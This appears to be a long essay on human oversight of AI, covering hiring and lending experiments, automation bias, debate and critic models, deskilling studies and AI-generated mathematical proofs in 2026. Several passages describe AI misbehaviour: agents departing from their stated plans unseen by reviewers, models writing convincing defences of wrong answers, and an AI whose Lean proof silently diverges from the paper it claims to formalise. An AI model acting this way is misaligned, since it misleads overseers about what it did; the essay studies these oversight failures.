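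The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Recruiters earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. Some professionals decided alone. Others had help from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told everyone with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

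The warning and the grades had no measurable effect on how closely people followed the advice. People were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. European Commission (2025), a summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

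Yet these professionals didn't follow the AI closely. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute their behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and reject automation bias as the explanation. People overruled the generic AI so often that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, though the experiment didn't test the AI without a person. Small groups of participants later told the researchers that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they wanted better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

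### Trusting the machine too much and too little

In other experiments, people did accept bad advice. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants couldn't identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard a poor algorithm even after seeing how it worked and using it for several rounds. The same article gives examples of successful oversight, including British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice.

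Language models give people new reasons to be too trusting. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers supervising AI agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Most of these shortcuts save time, but a reviewer who reads only the plan won't notice when the agent departs from it.

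People can accept too many of a machine's wrong answers and also reject too many of its right ones, as the reviewer of the 95% machine in the table does. She accepts about 93% of its answers, and an auditor who saw only that figure might suspect her of rubber-stamping. But about 70% of the answers she overrules are correct, so overruling even less often could improve the results. To tell the two problems apart, an employer must measure *d* and *f* separately, for example by slipping known errors into the answers she reviews and counting how many she catches.

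A warning about automation bias could therefore do harm. If it only makes a reviewer more suspicious of everything, she will catch more errors but also spoil more correct answers, and a very accurate machine gives far more correct answers than errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a different objection, that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI and so deals poorly with design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. The evidence on radiologists and recruiters supports this objection, since both groups knew what kind of system they were using and that wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

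### Helping a weaker judge

Evidence is mixed on whether people work better with a machine that explains its answers. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on team performance, whereas their 2026 analysis of generative AI links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. The later finding is tentative because the experiments that offered explanations also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the number of such comparisons they made.

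A larger gain also doesn't prove that people judged better. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and an explanation makes its reviewer more trusting, so that she overrules 1% of correct answers instead of 5%, but catches only 20% of errors instead of 40%. Their combined accuracy rises from about 92% to about 95%, although she now catches half as many errors. A useful explanation would have to look different when the machine is wrong, but a language model can write a convincing defence of a wrong answer too.

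Dividing the work between people and machines has better support. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw firm conclusions. By 2026 there were enough for Vaccaro and colleagues to find that dividing the work was associated with better results, whether measured against people alone or against whichever of the two did better alone. This too is a correlation, but it agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' advice to assign each X-ray to either a person or a machine.

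The table's reviewer shows why dividing the cases can work. Suppose the 95% machine marks 100 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects 12 errors and spoils three or four correct answers. Accuracy rises to nearly 96%, whereas reviewing everything lowered it to about 92%, and she does a tenth of the work. She never sees the other 20 errors, so this works only if the machine usually marks the answers it is likely to get wrong.

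Another approach gives the reviewer a second AI, called a critic, that looks for faults. An early test was *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI. Their critic found more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. So the critic can find possible errors and the person can throw out false alarms. In Toda's experiment on economic theory papers, by contrast, finding a flaw still took human judgement.

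False alarms matter a great deal when the machine under review is already good. If a critic helped the table's reviewer catch 70% of errors but she still spoiled 5% of correct answers, a machine with 95% accuracy would drop to just under 94%. To improve on the machine's accuracy, she would have to spoil fewer than 3.7% of correct answers. So a critic is most useful where it can point to something she can check quickly, such as an input that makes a program crash. A critic that only flags an economic forecast as doubtful gives her a second opinion that she can't evaluate either.

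Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't solve the whole problem could still follow a dispute over one decisive point. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters. Judges correctly answered questions about a story they hadn't read 84% of the time after hearing two debaters who had read it, and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

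These are large gains, though the models are now several generations old. Unlike many real overseers, the judges also had debaters who could find the answer in a text and support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. No text contains the answer to whether a tax cut will raise investment in ten years. In such a dispute, the judge might choose the better speaker, and both AIs might miss the same mistake, as Catalini and colleagues warn about AI checkers. A more demanding test would use questions that the debaters sometimes get wrong, and would compare the judge's accuracy with that of the best AI working alone.

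### When nobody can improve the answers

Even if a machine is so accurate that no reviewer, with or without help, can improve its decisions, people can still decide what it should aim for. In the hiring and lending experiment, removing gender and nationality from the AI's inputs did more against gender discrimination than warning the people who used it. It also lowered the lending model's measured accuracy from about 92% to about 85%, and the hiring model's from about 91% to about 85%. Whether fairer treatment is worth that loss is a question about values, which a more accurate machine can't settle. But a bank makes this choice when it buys or configures the system, long before a loan officer sees an applicant, so the officer who formally oversees the AI may have had no say in it.

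A person can also refuse to keep using a system. Like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, she can judge it by its past results. Suppose a machine's accuracy has dropped from 95% to 90%. A random sample of 200 past decisions would now contain about 20 errors on average instead of 10, a difference large enough for her to detect in most samples. But she has to find out which of those decisions were wrong, and often she can't. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Agarwal and colleagues point to the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors usually run follow-up tests only on patients they already suspect are ill.

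Finally, someone has to be responsible for the outcome. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people contribute moral responsibility, which machines can't bear, and a feel for situations that rules can't capture. Their main examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack him. They also treat judgement as a limited resource, which suggests saving it for the decisions that need it most.

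Wood and Rebera's claim about responsibility is stronger than their claim about judgement. They reason that if anyone could write such judgement down as rules, engineers would probably have built it into the machine already. But modern AI learns from examples, and it does many things that nobody can write down as rules. So even if nobody can write a skill down as rules, a machine might still learn it. To test the claim about judgement, experiments would have to compare experienced officers or doctors with machines on cases that call for this kind of skill.

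People need some power over a result to be responsible for it, whether or not they are more accurate than the machine. Wood and Rebera accept that a person may be present and still be unable to intervene. Nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, for example. Holding such a person legally responsible provides someone to blame without protecting anyone. It would be fairer to hold responsible the person who chose the system, set its goal and decided how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour, because that person had more power over the outcome.

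## Field data on professionals and students after AI arrived

The radiologists and recruiters in those experiments were professionals, but no patient was waiting for the diagnosis and nobody was hired. Field data come from ordinary work and study, where mistakes have consequences and people use a tool for months or years. But people usually don't get AI at random. If performance falls after a hospital installs a new system, its patients, workload or the season may have changed too. A field study is convincing only if it can rule out such causes.

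### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well she searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged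 nearly 28 years of experience.

Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so doctors may mostly have missed less serious growths. But advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

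Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without it (Scientific American, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). They also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and others, in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who have learned to wait for the marks may search less thoroughly without them.

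This differs from the process Bainbridge described, in which plant operators lost their skill because they no longer practised. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubts that anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks the doctors may have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if nobody maintains the ability to work when the AI fails.

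### Workload, patients and timing

Osmani's main objection is that AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without it. Those figures leave out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. Comparing how long they spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera could help check this, but Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report those times.

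The patients changed as well. Those examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the estimated drop in the odds of finding an adenoma grew from about 27% to 31%. So age and sex don't explain the result, but other differences might. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear how they selected patients from the wider trial.

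The results on AI days make it harder to blame lost skill alone. According to The Hospitalist, doctors in Poland found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier without any AI. Yet in 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may therefore have lowered detection in Poland on all days, or the doctors may have become so inattentive that the AI couldn't make up for it. The drop from 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.

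If the deskilling is real, some trials of AI may have exaggerated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for trials whose comparison group was doctors already used to AI, though Zhou points out that one would have to check each trial's design to know. In the Polish data, after AI was introduced, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with AI than on days without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced.

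The four Polish centres all introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so none could serve as a comparison for the rest. A stronger study would have included similar centres that didn't introduce it over the same winter. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande and other critics.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Mori also worked on the main study that did not find a loss, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

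| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a detection rate after AI anywhere from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

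The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while Budzyń and colleagues tested them while they still used it on other days. If the Polish doctors had merely got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, the habit could have faded once the marks stopped. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to miss. And the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

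The result for the less experienced Norwegians is even less certain. They were still learning during the study, and the last phase took place about 17 months after the first on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden some damage from AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at one Japanese centre also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while those below that rate stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

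A letter published in 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, the researchers had matched the patients on recorded characteristics rather than assigning them to AI at random, so those examined without AI may have been sicker. The letter warns more convincingly that if AI mostly helps doctors find tiny adenomas, the detection rate becomes a poorer guide to how many cancers they prevent.

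*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, concludes that the colonoscopy evidence as a whole is inconsistent. The evidence shows that experienced doctors might do worse without AI while they are getting used to working with it, but there is little sign so far that the effect lasts.

The evidence of lasting loss is clearer for skills that people stop using. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, and the study covers only one group of accountants. But they had largely stopped doing the work themselves, and the period of disuse was much longer than in any of the colonoscopy studies.

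### Word problems and graphs

The best field evidence on students has a built-in comparison that the Polish study lacked. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand over because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

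After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students began spending less time on math word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the time fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders (about ten years old). FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* (2026) reports that older students went from about four minutes per word problem to less than three. Rismanchian and colleagues think that some students pull the average down by spending only seconds on each problem.

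To find out whether this affected learning, the researchers turned to a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Students usually take it once without supervision, practise on the platform and then take it again. The researchers used the second test, and only those questions that the software had picked at random. For each question they estimated

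log odds of a correct answer = question's usual level + quarter's level + β × quarters since ChatGPT

where the last term applies only to word problems. The quarter's level captures anything that makes students better or worse at both kinds of problem, so β measures only how word problems changed relative to graph problems.

Over eleven quarters, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% in supervised tests, where they couldn't use a chatbot (β = −0.026 per quarter). In unsupervised tests, where they could use one, the odds rose by about 85% (β = +0.056 per quarter).

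FutureEd reports that the share of correct supervised answers fell from about 80% to about 60%, and describes this as a 25% reduction in the odds. Those figures are inconsistent. A 25% cut in the odds would lower 80% correct (4 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1), while a fall to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%. FutureEd may have taken its figures from a chart of unadjusted yearly averages, or treated the 25% as a fall in the share of correct answers. The smaller fall is the safer estimate, but it is imprecise because the analysis rests on 6,698 supervised answers, or about 300 a quarter. Starting from 80%, the statistical range runs from a fall to about 69% to almost no change.

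The comparison with graph problems rules out many other explanations. If students had missed lessons during the pandemic or cared less about mathematics, they should have done worse on graphs too, but they didn't. Students also answered word problems faster than before in unsupervised tests, while their speed in supervised tests didn't change. A general improvement in speed would have shown up in both.

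Other explanations are still possible. Word problems require more reading, so a decline in reading could lower those scores without affecting graph scores. That wouldn't explain why students did better on unsupervised tests, but they could be both reading less well and cheating. The unsupervised first test may also have caused part of the harm. If a student used a chatbot on it, the platform would have credited her with skills she didn't have and might then have given her less practice in them. AI would still be the cause, but a supervised first test could prevent that part of the loss.

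Rismanchian and colleagues also did not observe anyone using AI. They measured study time in one group of students and analysed test answers from another, so the study can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who learned less. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and FutureEd notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Still, the result agrees with Bastani and colleagues' randomised trial, in which pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored lower on an exam. I think AI use is the most likely explanation.

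The students probably never learned some of what earlier students knew, so this is evidence of never-skilling. Researchers may soon be unable to repeat the study, because graph problems will stop being a fair comparison now that newer AI can read a plot and operate a web browser.

### Customer-service agents and Go players

Other people have kept or improved their skills after AI arrived. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. During chats with customers, an AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most.

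The assistant sometimes stopped working without warning, and because agents didn't choose when this happened, the outages work like a small unplanned experiment. Agents who had used the assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before it arrived. The gain in speed was larger for those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that they had learned from it.

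One reason may be that the assistant, trained on past conversations, tended to suggest what the company's best agents would say. A new agent could see a good answer to the problem in front of her and watch how the customer responded. The best agents had less to learn from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Outages are a limited test because they are short and rare.

The agents learned from what good human colleagues already did, but professional Go players had to learn from programs stronger than any person. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years players could study with similar programs at home. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used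 a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

The players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than the new moves played before the programs appeared. Players can't consult a program during an official match, so they must have remembered or understood something from their study.

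It is harder to tell how much the players understood. A player could memorise a program's openings without knowing why they work. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, where the largest improvements came early in the game, when memorised sequences help most. But they also found that players made fewer and smaller errors. Younger players improved more than older ones. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed, though none seems likely to explain such an improvement on its own.

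### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so aviation has a long record of what happens to people who supervise machines. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

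Pilots also get worse at flying by hand if they practice too rarely. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than years of experience did. So a pilot with 20 years of experience may still land safely by hand, but less smoothly than a junior colleague who flew by hand last week.

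Regulators have responded by making practice compulsory. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand, recover from a stall and cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The 90-day rule mainly preserves skill at controlling the plane by hand, which Casner and colleagues found to be fairly durable. The simulator training is closer to the skills they found pilots lose, because a pilot with unreliable airspeed readings has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to trust.

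### Feedback, practice and incentives

Three conditions could explain why some groups lost skill and others gained: how soon people discover their mistakes, how much of the work they still do themselves, and whether anyone rewards them for doing good work without AI.

| Group | How soon they discover a mistake | What they still do themselves | Reward for unaided skill | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
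| Polish doctors | Years later, if ever | About half of examinations without AI | Little | Fell |
| College mathematics students | Often not until the supervised test | Little, if they copy answers | A better course placement | Fell on word problems |
| Customer-service agents | Within minutes | Choose every reply, usually with suggestions | Little | Improved |
| Professional Go players | After the game, from a program | Every official match | Prize money and ranking | Improved |
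| Long-haul pilots | At once | A few landings a month | Passing regular checks | Less precise by hand |

Incentives alone don't seem to be enough to preserve skills, since the students had a good reason to do well on the placement test. They may have underestimated how much practice they were missing. When a student pastes in a chatbot's answer, the platform marks it correct, so she gets no feedback on her own mathematics. If AI caused the Polish decline, working without AI part of the time isn't enough either, because those doctors did so about half the time. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually believes she has done a good examination when she sends the patient home.

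The pilots had the opposite problem, because they can see at once when the aircraft leaves its path, but long-haul crews fly too few approaches to stay precise. The agents rarely worked without AI, yet they still had to read each problem, choose a reply and deal with the result. So how often people work without the machine may matter less than whether they still make the judgements themselves and find out how good those judgements were. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five groups that differ in many other ways.

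Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods without AI and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. The audits are especially promising because a hospital could learn from them that its doctors' unaided detection was getting worse. But a doctor can't learn from a three-month average which adenoma she missed. Hospitals could record examinations done without AI, run the system on the video afterwards and show the doctor anything suspicious she overlooked. If a randomly chosen half of the doctors received this feedback and did better than the rest on their next days without AI, that would be good evidence that feedback protects skill.

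## Case reports from science: answers before explanations

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems. Software confirmed that some of these proofs were right, but nobody could properly explain why they worked. Mathematicians faced a different difficulty from a doctor who misses an adenoma, because she can see it when she watches a recording of her examination.

### The four-colour theorem

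Mathematicians had faced a milder version of this before. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that any five-colour map containing one of these arrangements could be made smaller and still need five colours. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no such map at all. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, far too long for anyone to repeat by hand.

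Some mathematicians doubted the program, and Georges Gonthier removed most of that doubt in 2005 by checking the entire proof with the proof assistant Coq. But the mathematician William Thurston had argued in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the main complaint came from people who already believed the theorem and wanted to understand it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes Thurston's remark that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". In Thurston's view, their success depends on whether their work helps people think more clearly.

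Thurston had learned this from his own career. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) that other mathematicians left the subject and advised students to avoid it. He had given his colleagues answers faster than the means to find their own, and he didn't think the subject was exhausted. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his tools. A person who is far better than everyone else can therefore drive people out of a field, just as a machine might.

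In 1976 people at least understood the strategy, and the computer only worked through the cases, but in the 2026 results AI supplied much of the argument.

### What Lean checks

Lean users write definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's own language. Lean treats the statement as a description of what would count as a proof, and the proof as code that must fit that description. A writer can skip a step by typing "sorry" or add an assumption as a new axiom, so anyone checking a finished proof must rule out both. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the need for such software a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result she relies on.

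Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 4 equals 0. A file may therefore contain a valid proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is always −1. An expert would notice this at once, but a similar mismatch would be much harder to notice in a statement about fluids or quantum fields, which may depend on hundreds of definitions.

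Writing a proof in Lean can help people understand it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still had small doubts about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with minor corrections, and simplified it even though they didn't fully understand it at the time. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through "the thick jungle that this proof is".

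When AI writes the Lean code, people don't have to work through the proof themselves. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself and concluded that it taught nothing about mathematics. Experts had understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, so the Lean version could make them only a little more confident in it. People working more slowly on their own Lean proof might have learned something, as Commelin's team did from Scholze's proof.

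### Navier–Stokes and a mismatched paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with a tiny part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down, and released a paper and a Lean proof.

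Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. A second model then took 17 hours to write the Lean version. The approach came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had layered infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that broke down, but the outside force acting on their fluid was not smooth enough for the official problem. The AI found a way to make it smooth. People therefore already understood the general idea but lacked an explanation of how the AI had overcome the last obstacle.

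The paper didn't provide an explanation that readers could easily follow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said he had great difficulty understanding anything from the paper's 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof and the paper contain different arguments. They explain how this can happen with a small example. Take the claim that

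*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

A user asked an AI to put her proof of a claim into Lean. The claim is true, because its left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and neither factor is negative on the claim's domain. But her proof was wrong. It replaced the left side with (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The AI returned a correct proof with the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that her own argument was sound.

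The usual procedure encourages such repairs. An AI drafts Lean code based on the paper, Lean checks the code, and the AI revises it until it passes. Nothing rewards the AI for staying close to the paper, and if the paper contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

In OpenAI's case, one lemma in the paper estimates the size of a solution from the input's derivatives, which measure how sharply the input changes. The paper uses four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to look for these discrepancies. It described each one in about three minutes, but they found checking its answers by hand slow and delicate.

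They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone who spends months on the paper, hoping to understand the verified argument, may be studying one that nobody has verified. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a program can solve in general. That rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but not a careful comparison of one paper with one Lean file.

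People also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the intended problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through "a controversial loophole". The official wording allows a smooth outside force, and the fluid in OpenAI's proof breaks down only with one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result that uses no outside force.

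### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "existence"

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction, for any number of dimensions. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin studying it.

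The third result was OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. This time OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they assessed it. On 10 November they accepted the result and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the code matched the problem but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long proof. They later released the manuscript, after what they called a good deal of controversy.

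Outsiders then argued about the words at the top of the file. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a physics blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes further properties. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of approximations settles down to a limit, but may reveal little about the limit itself. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Its author is openly hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can read the exclusion in the official text. Edward Witten, who helped to write that text, called the result a "very important milestone", but that does not settle whether it meets the prize's requirements.

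OpenAI also claimed a rigorous construction of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, the construction has no Higgs field and so is unrelated to the Standard Model. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle that objection, because the check doesn't test whether a mathematical object fits its name.

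### The Riemann hypothesis

Checkers found it much easier to settle what Alpöge had proved. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November Alpöge released a Lean proof and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he admitted in a footnote that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times).

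Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the work with AI generated more than 250,000 pages. The proof itself is 17 million lines long. A person who read one line per second, eight hours every working day, would need more than two years to read it without stopping to think.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. Mathlib contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted before anyone had a proof. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original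 files couldn't interfere. Nobody had to follow the argument to certify it, although people had to understand the hypothesis well enough to state it correctly years before.

| Claim | Announced | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth outside force | 8 September | Lean accepts the proof; the paper contains different arguments |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | 26 October | OpenAI's output is public for experts to study |
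| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | OpenAI's output is public for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | The committee accepted the Lean proof; critics dispute that it meets the prize definition |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both statement and proof |
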